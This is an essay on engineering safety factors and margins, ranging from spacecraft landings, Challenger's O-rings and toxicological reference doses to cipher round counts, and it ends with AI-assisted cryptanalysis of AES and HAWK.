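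In 1971, one of Apollo 15's parachutes failed during the descent, and the capsule hit the sea at 10 metres per second instead of 8.5. It had to absorb about 38% more energy, but the crew was unhurt. Zipay and colleagues include this landing in their list of spacecraft that exceeded their limit loads. Engineers didn't need to predict which parachute would fail, or why, because any such failure would affect the structure through a harder landing.

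The first flight of the Space Shuttle, in 1981, is a less clear case. When its boosters ignited, they sent out a pressure pulse at a higher frequency than engineers expected, which matched a frequency at which the orbiter naturally bends. One strut buckled, but the crew landed safely. This was a dynamic effect, as at Tacoma, but a brief pulse can raise the load only so far, whereas a steady wind can keep adding energy to a moving deck. For later launches, engineers used water to weaken the pulse.

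The condition also explains how a factor can cover a failure mechanism that nobody has thought of, which is Hansson's fourth item. Bridge engineers began to account for the repeated passage of heavy axles only between about 1930 and 1960. Older bridges with large static factors probably had some protection anyway, because fatigue depends on stress and a large factor keeps the stress low in every cycle. The Comet's factor did not protect it in this way because its cabin was too light and the stress at the cabin's corners was too high.

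Since each failure mode needs its own factor, Hansson's fourth item is true only of unknown mechanisms that depend on the same load or strength as the known ones. A designer can't check this for a mechanism nobody has identified. Similarly, an impact penalty could help with an unforeseen harm only if the harm increased the measured impact.

Engineers have other ways to protect against causes of failure that a safety margin doesn't cover. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles into four groups, only one of which is safety reserves. The others are "safe fail", procedural safeguards and inherently safe design, which removes a hazard altogether. Testing can also reveal failure mechanisms that nobody foresaw. The US government now requires engineers to test a model of every federally funded bridge in a wind tunnel, so they can design against flutter directly.

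Boeing took the safe-fail approach with the 707, a rival of the Comet. Its designers assumed that cracks would occur and gave critical parts alternative paths for the load, so that a crack would stop or turn before the cabin burst. This approach often makes an aircraft heavier or more complicated, but it can work without a correct estimate of when a crack will start, which de Havilland got wrong.

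The *Titanic* had an ordinary safety margin, since it could float with four of its 16 watertight compartments flooded. Because the owners thought it could not sink, they provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board, and about 1,500 died when it sank in 1912. Hansson argues that an engineer should insist on lifeboats even for a ship whose calculated chance of sinking is extremely low, because the calculation may be wrong. Lifeboats are useful no matter how many compartments flood or what made the hole.

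## Is using a safety factor rational?

Nobody can check whether a safety factor covers a cause of failure that they haven't thought of. Many reliability theorists conclude that engineers should stop relying on safety factors and instead estimate the probability of failure, decide how much it is worth paying to lower it, and build accordingly. Philosophers who defend safety factors reply that the probability of some dangers isn't worth estimating.

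### The case against a single number

The structural engineer Alfred Freudenthal argued against safety factors for decades. He called it absurd to keep refining stress calculations and then compare the results with limits found by dividing doubtful test data by "still more dubious empirical numbers called safety factors" (quoted in Elishakoff, 2001, *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*).

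Freudenthal's main objection to safety factors, set out in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962), was that load and strength both vary, so the ratio between them varies too. The safety factor is therefore a distribution of values, and a single figure gives only one point in it, such as the mean. He concluded that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety.

Elishakoff lists three possible definitions of the safety factor, and they can give different values for the same part. Suppose a part has a strength of exactly 200, and its load is 50 half the time and 150 the other half. Dividing the strength by the average load gives a factor of 2. Averaging the ratio of strength to load gives (4 + 1.33) ÷ 2, or about 2.67. The third definition, following the Soviet engineer I. A. Birger, is the value that the ratio stays at or above in 99% of cases, which here is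 1.33.

Freudenthal also objected that the factor leaves out time. If a structure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, its chance of failing is about 0.5% over 50 years and about 2% over 200, even though its safety factor stays the same. He thought designing for an infinite life was as unrealistic as designing for a zero probability of failure. In *Safety and the Probability of Structural Failure* (1956) he had already proposed basing factors on the expected variation in loads and strengths and on economic considerations. Vrouwenvelder's cost model takes a similar approach.

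A large factor can also mislead people. According to *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, high factors, combined with engineers' limited knowledge of how structures actually perform, have led some engineers to believe in absolute safety, which would take infinite resources. The aircraft factor of 1.5 misleads in another way, because it doesn't show how much other precautions contribute to safety. Acar, Kale and Haftka estimate in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety* that the factor alone is equivalent to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, which is higher than passengers would accept.

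### What counts as a probability

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, accept much of this but conclude that the two methods complement each other. They find probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure would achieve. If an analyst estimates that a corroded joint contributes ten times as much as wind to a bridge's chance of failure, the joint is still the first thing to repair even if both estimates are five times too low. But Doorn and Hansson think that in most applications there is too much uncertainty to give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

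In *From the casino to the jungle* (2009), Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating a decision as if it were made at a roulette table, where reliable probabilities are available for every outcome. He argues that safety factors avoid this fallacy and therefore deal with uncertainty better than probabilistic analysis does.

Whether Hansson is right depends partly on what a probability is. According to his *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the standard models of risk analysis use objective probabilities, meaning frequencies or physical tendencies. A type of failure that has never happened has no measurable frequency. But many reliability engineers treat probabilities as degrees of belief, which a person can always state. For them, "no meaningful probability" can only mean that the number would rest on very little evidence. The disagreement is then over whether such a number is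 better than none.

### The shape of the tail

Thin evidence is also a problem for quantities that engineers can measure, because tests often can't show which probability curve fits the extremes. The Danish engineer Ove Ditlevsen called this distribution arbitrariness.

Suppose that an engineer has measured a load with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Three common curves with that mean and standard deviation give these chances of a higher load:

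| Load exceeds | Normal | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 15.9% | 15.7% | 15.4% |
| 160 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 150 |
| 200 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 6,300 |

With a hundred measurements, the engineer would expect 15 or 16 loads above 120 whichever curve is right, and would probably see none above 200. So the engineer can't tell from the data which curve to use, even though the calculated chance of a load above 200 differs more than 500-fold between the curves.

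The strength that the part needs differs much less. To keep the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, a part of known strength would have to withstand 185 under the normal curve, 209 under the gamma and 228 under the lognormal. A designer who chose a factor of 2.3 would meet the target under all three. This is probably the best technical argument for thinking in factors, because a modest amount of extra strength makes up for a very large error in the probability. The argument is limited because nobody has shown that the true curve is one of these three.

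*Safety Factors and Reliability* (Elishakoff, 2004) discusses estimates of the safety factor that do not depend on the shape of the distributions. Assuming nothing about shape can require a very large safety factor. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance that the load exceeds its mean by at least $k$ standard deviations is at most $1/(1+k^2)$ for any distribution. To guarantee a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 from this bound alone, $k$ must be about 316, so the part must withstand more than 6,400, a safety factor of 64.

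Engineers can also set limits on the uncertain quantities instead of assigning them probabilities. If the load is certain to lie between 60 and 140 and the strength between 180 and 220, the worst combination gives a factor of 180 ÷ 140, or about 1.29. This is the simplest case of convex modelling, which still requires someone to decide where the limits lie. Elishakoff (1991), in *Essay on reliability index, probabilistic interpretation of safety factor*, recommends the method as a complement to probabilistic methods when information is limited.

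### The unsinkable ship

Hansson's other argument for safety factors is that a calculation cannot easily allow for its own mistakes. In his thought experiment, a shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and analysts calculate an extremely low probability of sinking. They also find that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, and that the money would save more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation could be wrong.

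Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the lifeboats cost $10 million over the life of the ship and would save 1,000 people if it sank. If the probability of sinking is 1 in 100,000, the lifeboats save 0.01 lives on average, at a cost of $1 billion per life.

Most people would want the lifeboats, but Hansson's reason for them, that the calculations may be wrong, would justify adding precautions without limit. The calculation that the lifeboats are adequate may also be wrong, which would support carrying a spare set, and then having a second ship sail alongside. An engineer who wants the lifeboats but not the second ship must believe that the remaining danger is too small to justify the cost. That requires at least a rough idea of how likely the calculations are to be wrong.

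### Giving the error a probability

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that rough idea in the calculation. They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and were writing about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. They point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the expert's own argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

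$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \lnot A)\,P(\lnot A)$$

where $\lnot A$ means that the argument is flawed. In their example a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The error could in principle go either way, but when the calculated probability is tiny, almost any probability under a flawed argument will be higher.

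The same two guesses raise the ship's chance of sinking only from 1.0 to 1.1 in 100,000, so the lifeboats still cost about $910 million per life saved. But if the argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and a ship built on a flawed argument has a 1 in 10 chance of sinking, the total chance of sinking is about 1 in 1,000. The lifeboats then cost about $10 million per life saved, which many governments would consider money well spent. Expected-utility theory, which tells people to choose the option with the best average outcome, can therefore justify Hansson's lifeboats.

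The drawback is that the decision now depends on the two guesses. In the second version, these account for 99% of the probability of sinking, so dividing the analysts' original estimate by ten would hardly change the answer.

Ord and colleagues do have evidence about how often arguments are flawed. One study that they cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and flawed papers often escape retraction. Another found errors in about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. From hospital dosing errors, they infer that a mistake in 1 of every 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess. They also separate three ways for an argument to fail:

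$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

where $T$ means that the background theory is adequate, $M$ that the model is adequate and $C$ that the calculation is correct. Suppose the theory is 99.9% likely to be adequate and the model 99%, and the calculation has twenty independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be correct. Then $P(A)$ is about 0.97, which leaves a 3% chance of a flaw. The Eurocode's target for an ordinary structure is a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000.

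Ord and colleagues have less evidence about how likely disaster is if the argument is flawed, and they say this probability is generally even harder to estimate. Many flaws are harmless. Ord and colleagues also concede that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, since that would take a further argument at a higher level. Hansson's difficulty therefore remains, although they have shown that rough guesses can be enough to change a decision. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion also helps, because both would have to fail.

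Structural engineers had begun to include errors of this kind decades earlier. Ang (1974) proposed adding errors of estimation and imperfections in the mathematical model to the spread of each quantity. If a load varies by 10% and the model that predicts it may be off by 15%, the combined spread is $\sqrt{10^2 + 15^2}$, about 18%. If the load is normally distributed and the strength is known, the safety factor that keeps the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000 rises from 1.43 to 1.77. This method works when a model is somewhat inaccurate, but it would not have helped at Tacoma Narrows, where the designers had left out the process that destroyed the bridge.

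Vrouwenvelder acknowledges that engineers still rely on quality checks and on structures that tolerate local damage, even though probabilities that express degrees of belief should in principle be able to cover every uncertainty. Similarly, when designers set the weight λ of an impact penalty, they can estimate how likely their objective is to be misspecified and how much harm would follow, or they can choose a cautious value without those estimates.

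### Safe enough

Clausen and Cantwell narrow the dispute by distinguishing a decision method, which is a procedure people follow, from a criterion of rightness, which defines which choice is right. Many philosophers who accept expected utility treat it mainly as a criterion of rightness. They don't think a driver should calculate probabilities before braking, and in many situations stopping to calculate would be wrong. Clausen and Cantwell conclude that a safety factor rule is better understood as a decision method. A probabilist can therefore accept that engineers should use safety factors, provided that the factors lead to roughly the choices a full calculation would recommend.

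They also compare factor rules to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. Their example is the driver's three-second rule. Two seconds would be too short for people with slow reactions, and four would add unnecessary distance because three is already safe enough.

Satisficing, or choosing an option that is merely good enough, has a well-known problem as a criterion of rightness. Henry Richardson asks how this can be rational when a better option is available. If "better" means better all things considered, then knowingly taking the worse option makes no sense. If it means better in only some respects, then satisficing is just ordinary trading-off. Satisficing can also fail as a decision method. If only one option is good enough, someone may have to examine every other option before finding it, which is as much work as looking for the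 best.

A more modest version applies the stopping rule to one quantity at a time. Once a drug is safe enough, its developers stop looking for a safer one and try to make it cheaper. Aircraft designers similarly meet the factor of 1.5 and then remove weight. A stronger aircraft would carry less, so they are not knowingly choosing a worse one. But then the factor reflects a trade-off between strength and weight, and Richardson could ask who weighed the two and how.

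Practitioners have adjusted safety factors after failures and new research, and in some cases have lost the reasons for particular changes. Clausen and Cantwell compare this history to a blindfolded walker who looks for the highest point in a hilly landscape by feeling the slope at each step and forgetting the earlier steps. A factor may therefore reflect experience that no current dataset contains, but nobody can check that experience. Clausen and Cantwell ask how good the statistics must be before a committee should overrule such a factor, and say they have no answer.

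Someone who cannot settle on one probability can still choose without a rule of thumb. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a rational person can hold a set of probabilities and a set of values. The person keeps every option that comes out best under at least one combination of the two, then picks the one whose worst expected result is least bad.

Suppose the ship's designers would spend up to $20 million to save a life, and consider any probability of sinking between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 to be reasonable. Without lifeboats, the expected loss ranges from $0.2 million to $20 million. With lifeboats that save everyone, it is their $10 million cost. Each option has the lower expected loss somewhere in the range, so both pass Levi's initial test. The highest expected loss is $20 million without lifeboats and $10 million with them, so the designers should fit the lifeboats. If the range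 had ended at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss without lifeboats would never have exceeded $2 million, and Levi's test would have eliminated the option of fitting them. The designers no longer need a single probability, but their choice depends on where they end the range.

### Dividing by ten, twice

Toxicologists use safety factors in a similar way, but *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) found no sign that toxicologists and engineers had ever discussed their shared problems.

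Toxicologists start from the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals. They commonly divide it by 10 to allow for differences between species and by 10 again for differences between individuals. They can divide further if the study was short or the data are incomplete. They call the result a reference dose, and regulators treat that dose and any lower one as safe. This assumes that less of a substance is never worse, which some toxicologists dispute.

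Clausen and Cantwell test the rule on an invented substance that causes blindness in rats. The highest harmless dose in the study is 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg), but the 95% confidence interval for the true figure runs from 2 to 7.3. In another invented study, humans are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats, also with 95% confidence. Combining the two ranges puts the highest harmless dose for humans between about 0.15 and 33 mg/kg, with at least 90% confidence. Dividing the rat dose of 4 mg/kg by the usual factor of 10 for differences between species gives 0.4 mg/kg.

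A dose of 0.3 mg/kg would therefore be acceptable under that factor, although the data don't rule out that it could blind people. Dividing by 10 again gives 0.04 mg/kg, which is below the whole range. But that second division is meant to protect unusually sensitive people, so using it to cover uncertainty about the species as well would count the same protection twice.

Clausen and Cantwell argue that better information sometimes justifies a larger safety factor. They are replying to the NRC, which said in 1988 that safety factors should shrink as uncertainty does, and to some toxicologists who agree. If new research showed that humans were 13 times as sensitive as rats to the substance in this example, the uncertainty would almost vanish, but the right factor for the difference between species would rise from 10 to 13. Research can justify a smaller factor only if it shows that the old one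 was larger than necessary.

### Combining factors and probabilities

Elishakoff tries to reconcile the two methods by calculating the factor from the reliability that engineers want. In his simplest realistic case, the strength is fixed and the load follows a normal distribution. If $v$ is the load's standard deviation divided by its mean, and $R$ is the required probability that the part survives, the safety factor is

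$$s = 1 + v\,\Phi^{-1}(R)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(R)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that the strength must lie. With a spread of 5%, a reliability of 90% needs a factor of only 1.06, and a reliability of 99.999% needs 1.21.

He suggests starting from a factor that engineers already accept for one failure mode and using the reliability it implies to set the others. Suppose they accept 1.5 for a failure mode whose load has a standard deviation of 10% of the mean. The strength is then five standard deviations above the mean load. If the standard deviation for another failure mode is 20%, the part needs a factor of 2.0 to be equally reliable against it. If engineers use 1.5 for both, the part will be weaker than it should be against one failure mode or heavier than necessary for the other. Eurocode writers choose partial factors in a similar way.

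This approach answers Freudenthal by making the factor a convenient way of expressing a probability. Engineers keep their simple check, and Elishakoff does not ask them to treat every variable as random. But the approach depends on having suitable distributions, and he quotes a complaint from 1970 that almost no data had been published on how stress and strength vary. When he described strength with one formula for a Weibull distribution, a common model for breaking strength, the calculated factors were below 1. He took this as a warning that putting probabilities into an engineering problem is not always advisable.

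A safety factor calculated from known variation doesn't give Doorn and Hansson what they want, because it contains no allowance for dangers outside the calculation. To cover those, engineers would have to add strength chosen by judgement. Ang and Amin had proposed something close to this in *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969), which combined an allowable risk with a separate "uncertainty factor" for incomplete information and imperfect knowledge. The engineer can then see how much of the margin comes from data and how much from judgement.

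Separating the two also helps with the complaint that factors hide value judgements. A reference dose is commonly defined as one "unlikely to put humans at appreciable risk". Clausen and Cantwell ask whether "unlikely" means one in two, one in a thousand or one in a million, and point out that science alone cannot settle whether a risk is appreciable. Yet toxicologists usually present the reference dose as a scientific result. Some researchers propose keeping the factors that estimate differences between species apart from those that reduce risk as a matter of policy. Clausen and Cantwell doubt that this is possible, because people use the same rules both to assess risks and to manage them, and can multiply all the factors together. Elishakoff suggests that factors also have a commercial motive, as a kind of "personal insurance" for design companies.

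Probabilists have an advantage here because they state their targets openly, so people can argue about whether 1 in 14,000 is low enough. But a target is a value judgement too, and it ignores whether a risk is chosen or imposed. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson points out that a risk someone takes to earn a fortune and a risk of the same size imposed on someone else are not equally acceptable.

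## What happens to engineering margins under pressure?

Most safety factor calculations assume that the load doesn't depend on the margin. This assumption holds for snow, which falls no more heavily on a strong roof than on a weak one, but fails when people respond to the margin. Designers trim structures until they only just pass, organisations reinterpret the rules they are supposed to keep, drivers use better brakes to go faster, and attackers look for whatever the margin doesn't cover.

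### Designs tuned to their limits

A structure designed for the least weight has the required margin and almost nothing beyond it, like the airliner wings that broke close to their target load. The lack of extra margin is a bigger problem when the designer tunes the structure against several failure modes at once.

A square steel tube used as a column can fail by bowing sideways as a whole, or its thin walls can ripple. If the amount of steel is fixed, a wider tube resists bowing better but has thinner walls. The load that causes bowing rises with the square of the width, and the load that causes rippling falls with the fourth power of the width. If both loads are 1,000 kN when the tube is 100 mm wide, then at 110 mm the walls ripple at 683 kN, and at 90 mm the tube bows at 810 kN. The strongest tube on paper is therefore 100 mm wide, where both failures occur at the same load.

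In the 1970s the British engineers J. M. T. Thompson and G. W. Hunt warned against this kind of optimum, because failure modes that coincide also interact. Walls that have begun to ripple are less stiff, so the tube bows more easily, and the bowing compresses one wall further. A real tube is never perfectly straight, so it carries less than 1,000 kN, and the loss tends to be greatest near the width that looked best.

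Their warning built on the work of the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter, who showed in his 1945 doctoral thesis how small flaws reduce buckling loads. A thin cylinder compressed from its ends is an extreme case, because many different patterns of rippling have almost the same buckling load. For a metal cylinder with a regular ripple along its wall, Koiter later found approximately

$$(1-\rho)^2 = 2.48\,\frac{\delta}{t}\,\rho$$

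Here $\delta$ is the height of the ripple, $t$ is the thickness of the wall, and ρ is the fraction of the perfect cylinder's load that the real one can carry. A ripple of 0.2 mm in a 2 mm wall is hard to see, but it gives ρ = 0.61, a 39% loss of strength. A safety factor of 1.5 calculated for the perfect shape is then actually about 0.92. Even a 0.02 mm ripple reduces strength by 15%. Koiter's ripple is close to the most damaging shape, and irregular dents usually do less harm, but the result explains why rocket engineers apply a knockdown factor before they apply the safety factor. A thick column that bows in only one way loses far less strength from a flaw of the same relative size.

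### The Challenger seals

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, but on several earlier flights gas had leaked past the rings or eaten into them.

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, describes how officials had justified flying again after gas eroded an O-ring to a third of its radius on an earlier flight. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, so officials concluded that there was "a safety factor of three".

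Feynman compared the erosion of the space shuttle's O-rings to a crack in a bridge beam. If a bridge is designed to carry its load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the design did not allow for any crack. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others.

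The officials also had a formula for predicting the erosion, but some of the measurements it was fitted to were twice as high as the curve. Feynman thought this scatter alone meant the next erosion could reasonably be twice as deep as the last, which would have reduced the supposed safety factor to 1.5, before any allowance for a stronger jet of gas. Moreover, the factor was based only on erosion. On the cold morning of the launch, the rubber was too stiff to spring back and close the gap as the joint flexed, and the depth of past erosion could not have predicted that. The Comet's makers had similarly relied on a margin against one failure mode to cover another.

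Feynman found the same loosening in the rules for the Shuttle's main engines, which had started with a real safety factor. The original rule required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. Inspectors then found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A factor of 2 on that blade set would have given a limit of about 690 seconds, but the new limit was the full 1,375 seconds.

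Defenders of the new 1,375-second limit pointed to one turbine that had run 3,800 seconds without cracking. The limit looked cautious because it was well below half that time, or 1,900 seconds. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, and later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Finally, officials argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, not a cracked one, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that cracks might always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he thought there was too little evidence to rely on that.

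In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People who repeatedly see a departure from the design without a disaster come to treat it as normal. They judge each decision against the last one, so no single step looks reckless. Vaughan and Feynman differ over who was at fault. Feynman mainly blamed management, which put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 when working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. (NASA eventually lost two in 135 flights.) Vaughan argued that engineers had also accepted the erosion, mostly by following the rules. She studied one organisation after a disaster, and hindsight makes it easy to see a pattern in decisions that looked reasonable at the time. Her explanation gained support in 2003, when foam struck and fatally damaged *Columbia* after years in which NASA had come to treat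 foam strikes as a maintenance matter.

In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described work as movement within a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unbearable workload, and accidents. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and workers try to reduce effort, so both move towards the accident boundary. People can usually see the first two boundaries but not the third, and where several safeguards overlap, one can lapse for years without any visible effect. Rasmussen doubted that a wider margin would solve the problem, because the same pressures would use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people approaching it.

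### Drivers with better brakes

Rasmussen's doubt about wider margins also applies to the people who use a product. A car's stopping distance rises with the square of its speed, so a driver whose new brakes cut that distance by 20% can drive about 12% faster and still stop in the old distance. Driving that much faster uses up the whole margin for a quicker journey, which researchers call risk compensation. Hansson treats it as established for better brakes, citing a single paper.

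The evidence is mixed on whether drivers respond to safer cars by driving less carefully. The best-known study followed taxis in Munich in the 1980s, some of them with anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning so that the driver can still steer. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers were less careful in several respects. But taxi drivers gain more from saving time than most people do. In 2009 Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang, of the US road safety agency, estimated that anti-lock brakes cut non-fatal crashes by about 6% for cars and had close to no net effect on fatal ones. Their estimates can't separate the effect of drivers' behaviour from the limits of the brakes themselves.

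The economist Sam Peltzman made the strongest claim in 1975, arguing that drivers had cancelled out the entire benefit of new American car safety rules by taking more risks. Later work has mostly not supported this. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belt use had saved lives, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers behaved more dangerously. People therefore seem to compensate in some cases, but seldom enough to cancel the whole gain. They are more likely to do so when they can feel the improvement, as drivers can with better brakes but rarely with a stronger door.

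The same applies to the workshop hook, whose breaking load is five times its rating. A worker who hangs 200 kg from it without incident learns that the rating is cautious, and may hang 300 kg next time. Reactor operators who raised their power after a more realistic calculation also used up some of their margin, but they needed a regulator's permission.

### The design-basis threat

Unlike drivers who brake late, some people intend to cause harm. Hansson notes that bridge engineers are responsible for a collapse but not, traditionally, for people who throw things from the bridge at passing ships. Nuclear engineers can't exclude deliberate harm from their responsibilities, because sabotage could release as much radiation as an accident.

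The NRC therefore defines a design-basis threat alongside the design earthquake. A plant's guards must be able to defeat a well-trained group with automatic weapons and explosives, possibly with a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. The NRC keeps the details secret, including the number of attackers, because attackers who knew that number could bring more people. An earthquake standard can be published without affecting earthquakes. A mock attacking force tests each plant at least once every three years.

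After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) increased the design-basis threat, the attack that nuclear plants must be prepared to repel. But it limits the threat to what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat, and leaves anything greater to the government. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the NRC had dropped some weapons from the threat after the industry objected. It said this gave the appearance that the NRC had considered what plants could afford to resist as well as what attackers might bring. In 2007 the NRC left a deliberate airliner crash out of the threat, and in 2009 it required designers of new reactors to analyse one separately. Engineers can design for a storm expected about once in 50 years, but nobody can estimate a similar interval for the design-basis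 threat, because its frequency depends on what attackers want and think they can get away with.

### Rounds in a cipher

Cryptographers have a lot of practice choosing margins against an intelligent opponent. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key. The most widely used cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), repeats a scrambling step, called a round, ten times when the key is 128 bits long. Fewer rounds would be faster but could leave patterns that an attacker could exploit. An attacker can always try keys one by one, but for this key length that takes $2^{127}$ attempts on average, far beyond any computer. Cryptographers count any method that needs less work than that as an attack, even if nobody could carry it out.

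The Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed AES under the name Rijndael. In *The Rijndael Block Cipher* (1999) they explain that nobody had found an attack on more than six rounds, so they added four "as a security margin". They chose four for two reasons. After two rounds every bit depends on every earlier bit, so four more rounds amount to an extra complete mixing at each end. The best attack followed a pattern through four rounds to break six, so breaking ten would take a pattern twice as long.

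The US standards agency, NIST, chose Rijndael from five finalists in 2000. Its report discusses a ratio that others had proposed and called a "safety factor", which is a cipher's total number of rounds divided by the largest number attacked. For Rijndael with a 128-bit key, the ratio was about 1.7 (10 ÷ 6), or about 1.4 (10 ÷ 7) if one counted an attack that needed nearly every possible message block. Serpent, another finalist, had a ratio of about 3.6, because cryptanalysts had attacked at most nine of its 32 rounds.

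NIST declined to rely on the ratio. A cipher that attracts more study will have more of its rounds attacked, so the ratio favours unfamiliar designs over well-studied ones. It also depends on which attacks are counted, since some worked only for rare keys or assumed impractical amounts of data. NIST chose Rijndael even though it judged Rijndael's margin "adequate" and Serpent's "high".

A cipher's safety margin can work against an opponent because a little extra computation by the user greatly increases the attacker's work. The best attack on six rounds takes about $2^{44}$ operations, and the best on seven now takes about $2^{90}$. The seventh round therefore takes the user a sixth more time but multiplies the attacker's work by about 70 trillion. Extra steel helps much less, since a hook twice as strong needs appreciably more metal and fails at twice the load.

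### Too many rounds or too few

Aumasson argues in *Too Much Crypto* (2019) that most ciphers now have more rounds than they need. Designers enter them in competitions where a single published attack can mean elimination, so they specify many rounds. Nobody lowers the number afterwards, because the people qualified to question it have no incentive to promote faster ciphers. He defines the security margin as the number of rounds specified minus the number known to be insufficient.

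Aumasson proposes nine rounds for AES with a 128-bit key. For ChaCha, another common cipher, he proposes eight rounds instead of 20, which would make it 2.5 times as fast. His evidence is that attacks on well-studied ciphers have improved slowly and then levelled off, and that attackers almost never break into real systems by defeating a modern cipher, but instead steal the key or exploit a software bug. In *Too Much Crypto explained*, a restatement that a language model drafted and he heavily edited, he compares the extra rounds to building every highway bridge to carry aircraft carriers.

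The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Aumasson quotes, took the opposite view in 2009. He argued that a cipher should have two or three times as many rounds as anyone can break, because attacks only get better, and suggested 16 rounds for AES with a 128-bit key. Aumasson replies that attacks also reach diminishing returns, and that one needing $2^{200}$ operations is as impossible in practice as one needing $2^{256}$.

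The attacks on seven rounds have improved a good deal, as these figures from NIST's report and from Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (2026), indicate:

| Year of attack | Operations to break seven rounds | Saving over trying every key |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $2^{120}$ | about 130 times |
| 2010 | $2^{116}$ | about 2,000 times |
| 2013 | $2^{99}$ | about 270 million times |
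| 2026 | $2^{89.3}$ to $2^{91.4}$ | roughly 50 to 200 billion times |

In those 26 years, nobody has found a useful attack on eight rounds with a 128-bit key. The best attacks on all ten rounds are only about four times faster than trying every key. Aumasson's claim that progress levels off therefore holds for the number of rounds broken, but not for the work needed to break a given number of rounds.

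An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the 2026 attack, rather than Nasr and Carlini, who work at the AI company Anthropic. The 2013 attack compares results computed forwards from the message with results computed backwards from the encrypted text, and a match reveals part of the key. Before each comparison, the attacker had to guess one more byte of the key, out of 256 possible values. The model devised a fingerprint of the data that is the same whatever that byte is, so one comparison replaces 256. Computing the fingerprint takes extra work, but after further improvements the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 one.

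The fingerprint relies on the algebraic structure of AES's substitution table, which the designers chose because it strongly resists two other kinds of attack. As with the square tube, tuning the design against known failure modes left it slightly more exposed to another.

The attack poses no practical threat. It needs $2^{105}$ message blocks encrypted under one key, and transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026). Nobody can run it in full, so the researchers tested its parts and ran the whole attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls the attack a modest improvement and doubts that all of the speed-up is real.

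### Revising a margin as attacks improve

Green took the second result much more seriously. It concerns HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics after about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing. This reduced the work needed to break the smallest version from $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. Doubling the key size would restore the margin, but small keys were HAWK's main attraction. According to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026), its designers withdrew it from NIST's process.

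Cryptographers have both raised and lowered other margins. The designers of the hash function Keccak increased its rounds from 18 to 24 during a NIST competition, after someone found a harmless irregularity in all 18. They later published a version with 12. When researchers cut their estimate of the security of one type of key from 128 bits to about 100, the internet company Cloudflare moved to a stronger type, although it acknowledged there was no practical risk.

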